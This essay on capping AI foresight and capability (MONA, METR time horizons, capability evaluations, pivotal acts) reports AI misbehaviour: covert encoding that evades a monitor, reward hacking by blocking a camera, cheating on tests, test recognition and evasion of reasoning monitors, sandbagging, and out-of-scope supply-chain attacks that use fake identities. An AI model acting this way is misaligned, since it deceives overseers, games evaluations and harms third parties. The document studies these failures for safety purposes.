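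In the loan task, the model first had to rewrite an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then accept or reject it based only on the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues used synthetic data in which nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrite. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favorably and those of an otherwise identical English teacher as worryingly tight. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its decisions.

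The third environment was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, and the camera would then end the episode. With a long enough horizon, the agent learned to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in for twice the reward.

Because Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon in this grid, their experiment is one of the few that show both a sufficiency threshold and a danger threshold. When the overseer's approval was perfect, the agent did the job properly with a horizon of one step and started cheating only at longer horizons. When they added errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job at all. Even with large errors, some horizons were long enough for the job but too short for the cheating. An agent needs less foresight when its overseer has more, so the sufficiency threshold depends on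 the overseer as well as the task.

The approval must not depend on results. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made the final decision, and the copy's success determined the approval. The agent soon learned to sway the copy with its tone, and the hidden discrimination returned.

MONA also gives up strategies that the overseer can't understand. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning that move, because no overseer would have approved of it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate, but they don't recommend MONA for current ones, where better monitoring is probably enough.

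### Regulating agents that plan far ahead

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, argues that governments should restrict long-term planning agents, which are systems that choose between plans according to how well they expect each one to serve a goal over a long period. The article, whose authors include Stuart Russell and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, argues that such agents have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control. Its main proposal is that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable ones, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to do so.

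A regulator would have to identify these agents from their design and the resources used to build them because, according to the article, tests are unlikely to reveal the dangerous tendencies once an agent is capable enough. The proposal therefore includes mandatory reporting. The regulator could make this assessment before anyone runs the system, but a fixed resource limit would loosen over time, as a cap on training compute would. The regulator would also have to decide how long "long-term" is, and whether a model counts if its developer trained it on short tasks and a customer then told it to run a business for a year.

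*Position* (2025) proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. An inspector could count the actions in a log without knowing the agent's goals. But the count would be a poor measure of foresight, because an agent could take a million actions to copy a telephone directory with little planning.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, introduced the best-known measure with "horizon" in its name in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It does not measure how far ahead the model looks. To estimate it, METR's researchers time people on a set of tasks, have the model attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates its success rate to task length.

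The time horizon therefore measures how difficult a task a model can complete, while the planning horizon is how far ahead it looks when it chooses. A mortgage calculator looks thirty years ahead but would fail almost any one-minute programming task, and a model could finish a twelve-hour task while attaching no value to anything that happens afterwards. The time horizon also differs from the time a model spends working. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

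METR's time-horizon figures have risen very quickly. In January, METR (2026) put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, although Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the task set contains too few tasks that long.

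Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or computer security, and come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people METR timed had little background on each task, so a 12-hour task is closer to 12 hours of work for a new hire than for somebody who knows the project. METR found that models do worse on messier work.

In June 2026, METR (2026) got three very different estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model had cheated on some of the tasks:

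| Treatment of the attempts that cheated | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these measurements robust. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, so the upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

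Later evaluations rely less on a single figure. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five chosen tasks, including a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, followed in November. Its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse when a task required judgment. METR's staff had models design new evaluations and found none of the designs useful.

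Results from ordinary work are lower still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's figures with data that AI companies have published about their own research. Claude Mythos Preview succeeds 80% of the time on METR tasks about 4 hours long. On real tasks inside the companies, models succeed 80% of the time at task lengths of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment by Naam to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. The comparison is rough because the companies' models and methods differ from METR's, but the gap is very large.

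A long time horizon still matters to how dangerous a system is, because gaining power over several years requires the ability to do long and difficult work. The planning horizon affects whether a system has a reason to try this, while the time horizon is some evidence of whether it could succeed. A regulator who capped only the time horizon would, as with a cap on test scores, be limiting the system's ability.

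### What a short planning horizon leaves open

A short planning horizon removes a motive for slow schemes, but it doesn't rule out catastrophe, because the system has no reason to avoid harm that comes after the horizon. For example, a system that maximizes its score over the next hour might release a computer worm if that raised the score in time, even though the damage could last for years.

The number of steps is a poor measure of this unless somebody also limits what a system can do in one step. A step might be a single word or a finished program sent to a million computers. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step safely below the size at which the agent could do unacceptable damage. They add that this could severely restrict a strongly superhuman system, and nobody knows how severely. MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, for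 example, the model could write the expected answers into its program.

Many short steps can also add up to a long project. Evolution has no foresight, yet it produced eyes and wings over millions of years. A series of short-sighted agents could expand a company's influence for decades if each one were rewarded for a small, immediate increase. None of them would be planning to take over the market, and an inspector who checked each agent's horizon would find nothing wrong.

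A system may also look further ahead than its training rewarded. The language models that choose a rhyme before writing the line, for example, began by learning only to predict the next word. Farquhar and colleagues concede that agents with short-sighted training can still act over longer periods. If developers also give a model a lasting character, it may pursue schemes that its training never rewarded. An engineer can read the discount factor or the episode length off the training code, but the finished network contains no such number, so its planning horizon is hard to measure.

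The most useful projects usually take a long time. Stopping every dangerous AI project could take years, and the early steps would make sense only given the later ones. Short-sighted agents can still contribute if someone else has the plan, just as a bricklayer can help build a cathedral without thinking past the end of the week. With MONA, the overseer has the plan, so the agents can carry out a long one only if the overseer understands why each step helps. People who already had a complete plan for a pivotal act could perhaps use short-sighted AIs to carry it out. If they needed an AI because they couldn't work out the plan themselves, some part of the system would have to look as far ahead as the plan does.

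## Scores on capability evaluations

Capability evaluations test whether an AI system can complete dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a company's network or designing a virus. Anyone with access to a system can give it a task and see whether it succeeds, but nobody can determine its planning horizon by inspecting the finished network.

Capability evaluations test for hazards directly. A test of virus design can distinguish a system that designs viruses from a paper-folding robot, which a number of bits can't do. Evaluations are also the only candidate measure that developers regularly use when they decide how to release a model. Compute thresholds appear in law, but they sort models by size. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, has studied more than 30 leading systems over two years, including their abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology.

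Capability evaluations test only for hazards that somebody has already listed. A model can pass every evaluation and still have a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for.

### From a score to a limit

OpenAI's policy on dangerous abilities, the Preparedness Framework, has two main levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automatically finding and exploiting useful security flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways for a model to be Critical. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

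OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and later gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating. In August, it announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra. On September 1, it concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so.

Part of the evidence was Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*. But OpenAI worried that the test's material might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than Sol on this test too, and while taking it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

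Experts also tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. It built one attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

ExploitBench uses known flaws, but the threshold concerns unknown ones, so even a score of 100% could not show on its own whether the threshold was met. The definition also requires success against "many" systems without giving a number, so OpenAI had to judge whether its results on a few targets were enough. Another company could apply the same definition to the same results and reach a different conclusion.

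Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help that would let people with a basic technical background make known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with new ones. Anthropic judged that the model behind Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It considered its tests of biological design skills when making that judgment, but didn't base the decision automatically on the results. In June, Anthropic had placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 too, although it thought the model could significantly help well-resourced groups if used without safeguards.

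For CB-2, Anthropic had to decide whether a model lacked a capability, which is harder than showing that a model has one. One working attack is enough to show that a model can build attacks, but a model that fails to design a weapon a hundred times might still succeed with better instructions.

Crossing a threshold brings extra safeguards but doesn't lower a model's ability. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, trained it to refuse more requests and restricted its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to get around safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also added monitors that check Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop it.

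OpenAI's next model crossed more thresholds. In November, the company rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. It also rated the model High in AI self-improvement, a first for a model it had released to the public. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes the ratings and praises OpenAI for admitting the self-improvement one. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate sets of biological tests for the High and Critical levels, so a developer can keep measuring after a model crosses the High threshold. The thresholds serve as warnings, but to follow the minimality principle, a developer would have to treat one as a limit and stop increasing the ability when the model reached it.

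### Why a score is a lower bound

Solving a problem shows that a model has the ability to do so, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may have had unclear instructions, unsuitable tools or too little time. Evaluators call the effort to bring out everything a model can do "elicitation", and they can rarely be sure they have finished.

A model's score can depend greatly on its harness, the software that presents the task, passes the model's actions to the test and manages what the model remembers. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published two results for the same model on the same day. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory.

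The foundation uses the standard harness to compare companies more fairly. A safety engineer has more reason to care about the higher score, because a determined user will choose whichever harness works best. If a regulator had banned models that score above 80%, Astra would have been legal with one harness and illegal with another, even though its weights were identical.

AISI has found that an agent's measured ability also depends on how much computation it may use. Raising the cap changes the difficulty of the tasks the agent can solve and even how fast the leading models appear to improve. In one series of cyber tests, AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 still succeeded on almost all of the longest tasks, so AISI could not reliably estimate how much further their ability went.

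AISI gave models far more freedom in a later test called Zero Energy, which simulated the computer network of a company that does sensitive research. AISI spent five months building it and expected no model released in 2026 to complete it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The network had separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI gave the model only the goal of recovering the scrambled password of the research section's chief administrator.

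GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, cost $168 and used 73 million tokens, about 29 times the 2.5 million token cap in the earlier series. An evaluator who had stopped each run at that cap might have recorded a failure and concluded that the network was safe.

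The jump from no successes to complete success would also make the score hard to use as a ceiling. A developer might plan to stop training when a model breaks into the network one time in ten. But if one release never succeeds and the next always does, the developer finds out only after the model has passed that limit. Testing more often during training would help, as would easier versions of the task on which a weaker model could show partial progress.

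AISI describes its results as a minimum that better software, larger budgets or a human guide could improve. That minimum applies only to the simulated network, which was in some ways easier to attack than a real one. It had no security staff to notice the attack, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems from the start. A model's score can therefore be lower than the best it could do on the test and still exaggerate how well it could attack a real company.

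Other errors push scores up. A model may remember answers from its training data, as OpenAI feared with ExploitBench, or it may cheat. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that cheats shows less of the skill the evaluators wanted to measure, but it may show another skill they should worry about, such as finding a way into the scoring software.

### When a model recognizes the test

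Evaluators can fix a bad harness or a small budget once they notice the problem, but correcting for a model that behaves differently because it detects a test is harder.

In a September 2025 study with OpenAI, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, found that models sometimes wrote in their private reasoning that they were probably being tested, and that they misbehaved less when they did. Training the models not to act covertly made these remarks more common. Part of the improvement in their behavior may therefore have come from recognizing tests, and might not carry over to ordinary use.

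OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as thezvi quotes it, reports that the model showed more signs of awareness that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and that it was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. An evaluator who searches that reasoning for remarks about being tested may therefore find fewer of them even if the model has noticed just as much.

A model can also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It would have a reason to if it expected a high score to lead to restrictions. thezvi notes that some of GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on biology tests fell slightly and says he worries about sandbagging. He offers no direct evidence of it, and a slight fall has many innocent explanations. But someone who sees only the score can't tell whether the model became slightly less capable or underperformed on purpose.

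AISI has tried ten methods of detecting sandbagging in an exercise where one team hides it and another looks for it. Evaluators can also make tests more realistic, but models are good at noticing details. When AISI placed an AI agent in a closed environment on its research platform, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one human operator was, and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research.

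Sandbagging, in which a system deliberately scores below its ability, matters more for the minimality principle than for ordinary product testing. A designer who keeps lowering a system's ability until it no longer gets a dangerous score is also selecting for systems that can hide the ability. For example, if one version in a thousand sandbags and every other version fails the safety test, only the sandbagging version will pass.

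### Ability and inclination

In most capability evaluations, testers instruct a model to do something dangerous and record whether it can. The scores don't measure whether the model would do the same thing without instructions, so a model with a high score may still be unlikely to cause harm.

AISI investigated the second question for one kind of harm, the supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that the real target uses. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) placed models partway through a difficult hacking exercise. They told each model which computers it was allowed to attack, gave it a summary of earlier work in which everything had failed, and made it appear to have internet access by accident. Other language models simulated every website, computer and person, so no real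 attack could occur.

In the worst cases, the model identified a piece of public software that its target used, looked up the maintainer, and wrote malicious code on its own machine. It then created a fake identity and used it to submit the code to the maintainer, sometimes after sending harmless contributions to win trust. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra reached this last stage in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

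In the ten scenarios where Astra had most often gone out of bounds in early testing, it carried out the full attack in 26 of 50 runs. After Souly and colleagues added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it did so in 4 of 49. The added sentence did not change Astra's hacking ability, so a capability evaluation would have given the same score with or without it.

Separating inclination from skill is harder in the other direction. Many runs ended because the model couldn't solve a simulated CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out machines, or obtain a disposable email address before its budget ran out. Souly and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower bounds. A more capable model with the same inclination would get further and score higher, so part of the gap between Astra and Sol may come from a difference in skill.

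Astra's reasons were also hard to interpret. In the same ten scenarios, it asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, and in 44% it took permission from an automated reply that told it to use its best judgment. It sometimes justified an attack by arguing that the target was simulated. In one case, it claimed that a 64-character string must be fake because it had only 63 characters. Souly and colleagues think that Astra may have carried out some of the attacks because it suspected a simulation, but they also raise the possibility that it was looking for an excuse.

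OpenAI's own test ranked the models in the opposite order. OpenAI gave them very hard hacking tasks and a chance to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark's environment, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date four weeks before AISI published its finding.

Both results can be right, because the tests gave the models different opportunities to misbehave. Sol may be more likely to attack the systems around a test, and Astra more likely to attack a third party's software when it has no other approach left to try. If so, no single measure of inclination can rank models in general. AISI built its scenarios from past incidents, and it regards finding new kinds of failure as an open problem.

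One of those incidents occurred during AISI's own testing. AISI ran one cyber exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. A capability evaluation is supposed to reveal dangers before anyone uses the system, but testing the most capable systems can itself cause harm, so evaluators need a secure environment before they know exactly how dangerous a system is.

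A limit on ability works regardless of the system's inclinations or its user's intentions. If a system can't write malicious code, nobody has to predict whether it would write it in a new situation. Measuring inclination is still worthwhile for systems that developers have decided to make capable, but a good result applies only to situations like those in the test.

### From a score to harm

Even an accurate measure of ability isn't a measure of how much harm would follow. In biology, the most direct evidence comes from a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked with AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, and tried to learn skills that together resemble those for building a virus from its genetic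 sequence. Of the participants, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.

The participants received goals but no instructions. To complete the core sequence, they had to keep human cells alive, assemble two pieces of DNA correctly and produce the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models already outperformed experts on some tests of biological knowledge and laboratory planning.

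The trial doesn't show that the models were useless, because it could have missed a considerable difference between the two groups. Hong and colleagues designed it expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few participants finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Partial results favored the group with AI. In that group, 68.8% of people grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

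The records of what people did suggest that high-scoring models helped them so little for reasons that a test with expert-written questions doesn't measure. For growing cells, the models gave usable step-by-step instructions. For assembling DNA, they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner couldn't spot these errors. Forty percent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, presumably because keeping cells free of contamination is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

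The trial is weak evidence about current models, which are more than a year newer, and about experts, who can recognize a wrong answer and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. But it suggests that, as with biological design tools, the harm depends on the user as well as the model.

The gap may be smaller in cybersecurity, because a model can carry out the whole attack itself, but it hasn't disappeared. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, an official of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the Zero Energy result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization or evade a capable security team. He also thought that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. In Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra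 solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI points out that an attacker would first have to get into the network and then outpace anyone watching it.

These conditions change while the model stays the same. Better computer security reduces the harm people can do with a model that has a given score, and good public videos on laboratory technique increase it. A developer who sets a threshold on a score is forecasting the conditions in which people will use the model, and has to revise the threshold when those conditions change.

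### Whether one ability can stay low while others rise

A designer using evaluations to limit a system's capabilities would want it to score high on its task and low on every dangerous capability. This may be impossible if all abilities improve together.

To a large extent they do. The capability scale that Ho and colleagues built, which underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, assumes that one number per model is enough to predict its results. Each test b has a difficulty D and a slope α, which describes how sharply the test separates weaker from stronger models. A model with capability C should then score

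score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

With α = 1, a model whose capability C equals the difficulty D scores 50%. If its capability is one unit higher, it scores 73%, and if it is two units higher, 88%. The researchers choose the values of C, D and α that best fit all the published results, which lets them compare models that never took the same test. A common factor of this kind accounts for much of the variation in scores.

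After testing Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, AISI similarly described their hacking skill as a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, The Decoder reports. If that is right, a company that trains a model to program better will also make it better at hacking, even if it doesn't intend to.

The formula also gives a way to check how well a single factor explains the scores. It implies that the log-odds of a score (the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures) equal α(C − D). The difference in log-odds between two models on the same evaluation is therefore α times their difference in capability. The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra. The first four rows use OpenAI's results, and the last two use results from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems.

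| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 65.7% | 72.6% | 0.32 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (software work by typed commands) | 37.3% | 57.9% | 0.84 |
| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 41.4% | 1.16 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro (finding items on a screen) | 76.9% | 92.7% | 1.34 |
| CyScenarioBench (long cyberattacks) | 27% | 59% | 1.36 |
| Evasion challenges | about 52% | 52% | about 0 |

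Unequal gains don't refute the common factor, because the tests may have different slopes. The last row is harder to reconcile with it. If Astra is more capable than Sol but its evasion score hasn't changed, the slope for evasion must be close to zero, meaning that these challenges measure something the common factor leaves out. Evasion didn't improve even though other hacking skills improved sharply. Two models are a very small sample, though, and evasion might catch up in the next release.

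Larger comparisons also find more than one dimension. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) describes a main dimension along which nearly all scores rise together, and a weaker one that separates models by style. Models at one end of the weaker dimension, including many of Anthropic's Claude models, are relatively good at long tasks with tools and relatively poor at mathematics and interpreting images.

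A common factor in evaluation scores describes the models that companies have chosen to build. Most companies train on similar collections of text and try to improve nearly everything at once, so the scores move together, as one would expect. Pupils who take the same lessons also tend to do well or badly in all subjects, but one who never attends chemistry can still become good at French. Researchers would have to try to keep a model's ability low in one area to find out whether it can be done.

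Researchers have done this most successfully with biology. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored near chance on the stricter test of biological-threat knowledge and lost almost nothing elsewhere. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering was also effective and selective in open-weight protein models, though the effect might not survive further training. The common factor didn't prevent this because these models lacked a set of facts that other tasks rarely required.

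Hacking is a less promising case. Programmers find flaws to repair by much the same reasoning that attackers use to exploit them. A model that refuses to hack still has this skill, and removing it through training would presumably make the model worse at repairing software too. A designer may be able to build an expert programmer that knows no virology, but probably not one that can't break into other people's computers.

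## Whether anyone could find the least level that suffices

A designer who can't build an expert programmer without also building a hacker could still try to limit both abilities to the level the task requires. The obvious way to find that level is to start with a system that is clearly too weak, have it attempt the task, raise its ability a little after each failure, and stop at the first success.

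Yudkowsky suggested something similar in 2021, when he and the AI researcher Richard Ngo debated online how hard AI alignment is. One of Yudkowsky's tactics for carrying out a pivotal act with minimal danger was to limit some internal setting of the AI, such as how much earlier material it can attend to. The operators would raise the limit slowly, and only as far as the problem required. He didn't think such tactics, even combined, would make the act safe.

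### What the procedure needs

The AI must be able to attempt the task more than once. An AI that fails to paint a car can try again the next day. But a failed attempt to stop every dangerous AI project would alert the people running them, who might hide their computers or hurry to finish. A second attempt would then be harder, so the sufficiency threshold would rise while the developer was looking for it.

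The failures also have to be harmless. A system can be too weak for its task and still strong enough to do damage, as AISI learned when agents in a cyber exercise acted against real organizations. If systems become dangerous at a lower level than the task requires, the developer reaches the dangerous level first. The earlier trials may give no warning, because a harmless failure just below that level can look the same as one far below it.

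Finally, the level has to mean the same thing when the system's circumstances change. A new harness can raise a model's score sharply, as it did for GPT-6 Astra. Ngo imagined an AI that could do experiments lasting a few days but would lose track of what it was doing over a month. Yudkowsky replied that a limit on what an AI can attend to may fail if anything it still sees leaks information about earlier events. He also recalled that the language model Transformer-XL was trained with a window of about 380 tokens and then worked with about 4,000. If his figures are right, a developer who treated the training window as a limit would have underestimated the model's usable window about tenfold.

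The level that suffices also depends on the people who help the system. In a later conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo said he expected few sudden jumps in the effects of AI, because people would fill in for whatever the AIs couldn't yet do. Smoother growth might make it easier to proceed in small steps, but the trials would then measure the AI and its helpers together. A level that suffices with expert engineers might not suffice with a weaker team, and a level that is harmless when the experts use it might be dangerous when someone else does.

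### When a step is too large

Suppose the sufficiency threshold is 65 on some scale, which the developer doesn't know, and each step doubles the level. The developer tries 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, fails each time, and succeeds at 128. That is 1.97 times the level the task required. In general, if each step multiplies the level by r, the last failure is below the sufficiency threshold S, so the first success x satisfies

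S ≤ x < rS.

The developer stops in time if the danger threshold D is 150, but if D is 100, the first success comes at a level that is already dangerous. The developer can be sure of stopping in time only if D is at least r times S.

When the gap is narrower than that, the result depends on where the steps fall. If the threshold S is equally likely to lie anywhere between two steps on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the first success is already dangerous is 1 − log(D/S) ÷ log r. The table gives some examples.

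| Danger threshold compared with sufficiency threshold | Steps of 100% | Steps of 50% | Steps of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 times as high | 93% | 88% | 49% |
| 1.2 times as high | 74% | 55% | 0% |
| 1.5 times as high | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 times as high | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Smaller steps require more trials. Starting from 1, doubling takes 8 trials to pass 65, while steps of 10% take 45. If each trial carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, the smaller steps would raise the total risk from 0.8% to 4.4%.

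A chance failure can also lead the developer to choose too high a level. Suppose a system at 128 succeeds four times in five. With one attempt at each level, the developer has a one-in-five chance of seeing a failure there and moving on to 256, almost four times the threshold. Three attempts at each level would reduce that chance to 0.8%, but triple the number of trials at every level that fails.

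After succeeding at 128, the developer could repeatedly halve the remaining interval and would reach 65 in six more trials. But this is useful only if running the system at 128 did no serious damage.

The calculation also assumes that ability rises smoothly with the setting. In the later conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky argued that complicated systems often contain thresholds, and that people imagine one smooth curve because they don't know the details. The jump from no successes to complete success on AISI's hardest cyber test partly supports this. If ability jumps from 30 to 90 when a setting rises from 99 to 100, no setting produces an ability of 60, even if the steps are made smaller.

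### Whether a weak act could be pivotal

Yudkowsky thinks no AI would be both capable enough for a pivotal act and weak enough to be safe. In his 2021 dialogue with Ngo, he expected that, at best, only a few developers would have AGI for the first three months to two years. During that time, somebody would have to stop the many others who would soon have AGI from destroying the world. If people could do this without an AGI, he reasoned, they could do it now, and he knew of no way they could. He concluded that the act must require thinking that people can't do, and he doesn't believe an AI capable of such thinking would be safe.

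He stated the conclusion more strongly in *AGI Ruin*, where he wrote that nobody had found a weak pivotal act because none exists. The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, quotes this passage and agrees with it.

The argument is weaker when a task needs more people rather than more ability. Checking all the world's important software for flaws might take far more security experts than there are, even if each check required only ordinary expertise. Many copies of a fairly modest AI could perhaps do it. Yudkowsky could still reasonably ask how better software would stop somebody from building a dangerous AI on their own computers. The failure to name a weak pivotal act is some evidence, but not proof, that none exists.

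Ngo and Yudkowsky both looked for the task that needs the least dangerous thinking, and they chose different ones. Ngo proposed alignment research as the pivotal act. He expected AIs to become strongly superhuman at understanding the world before they became strongly superhuman at seeking power. Evolution shaped human brains for gaining power and hardly at all for science, while developers can train an AI on scientific problems directly. Yudkowsky thought that solving alignment would require an AI to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He preferred to have it engineer microscopic machines, which he considered less dangerous than alignment research but still extremely dangerous.

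They came closest to agreement on mathematics. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI might become superhuman at proving theorems by learning a huge number of fairly shallow patterns. He thought that analyzing data from experiments that others had designed and run might be more dangerous than mathematics but less dangerous than active science. An active scientist has to plan experiments, which means looking for actions that will have particular effects. But he knew of no pivotal act that required only the safer kinds of work.

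Ngo replied that an AI could have a limited ability to reason about its effects on the world, depending on its training data. Yudkowsky thought the amount of this ability mattered less than the equipment underlying it. Making a single mRNA vaccine in the sixteenth century would have required almost as much as making millions. If he is right, a developer could turn up a setting for a long time without result, and then the AI could gain the abilities needed for the task and for a catastrophe at almost the same time.

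Yudkowsky compares the problem to building an AI that can drive red cars but not blue ones. He thinks this is possible in principle, but that training an AI on red cars will tend to produce methods that also work for blue cars. Ngo pointed out that ignorance can also make abilities seem more closely connected than they are. Yudkowsky agreed and gave the example that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be more likely to assume that any creature that can see can also hear.

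People have overestimated how much general ability some tasks require. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo observes that AIs have met several grand challenges, such as chess, with far less generality than people had expected. Yudkowsky admitted that in 2008 he couldn't have foreseen that AlphaFold 2 would predict protein shapes in 2021, well before AIs reached human-level general intelligence. He added that if designing microscopic machines were the same kind of problem, a later version of AlphaFold might do it just as safely. He doubted that it was the same kind of problem, so part of the dispute is about chemistry.

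Developments since 2021 offer some support to both Ngo and Yudkowsky. Language models now complete software tasks that take skilled people many hours, and they have not taken over the world, which is roughly the order of events Ngo expected. But AISI considers their hacking skill a by-product of general improvements in reasoning and coding, as Yudkowsky's comparison with cars would suggest.

### Plans that somebody else carries out

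Ngo also suggested that an AI could write plans for people to read but not carry them out itself. Yudkowsky sees no obvious difference, because a dangerous DNA sequence is equally dangerous whether a person copies it into an email or the AI sends it straight to a laboratory. He thinks the danger depends on how hard the plan was to find. A one-line program that outputs an instruction for Ngo to save the world is perfectly safe, but Ngo would still have to work out how.

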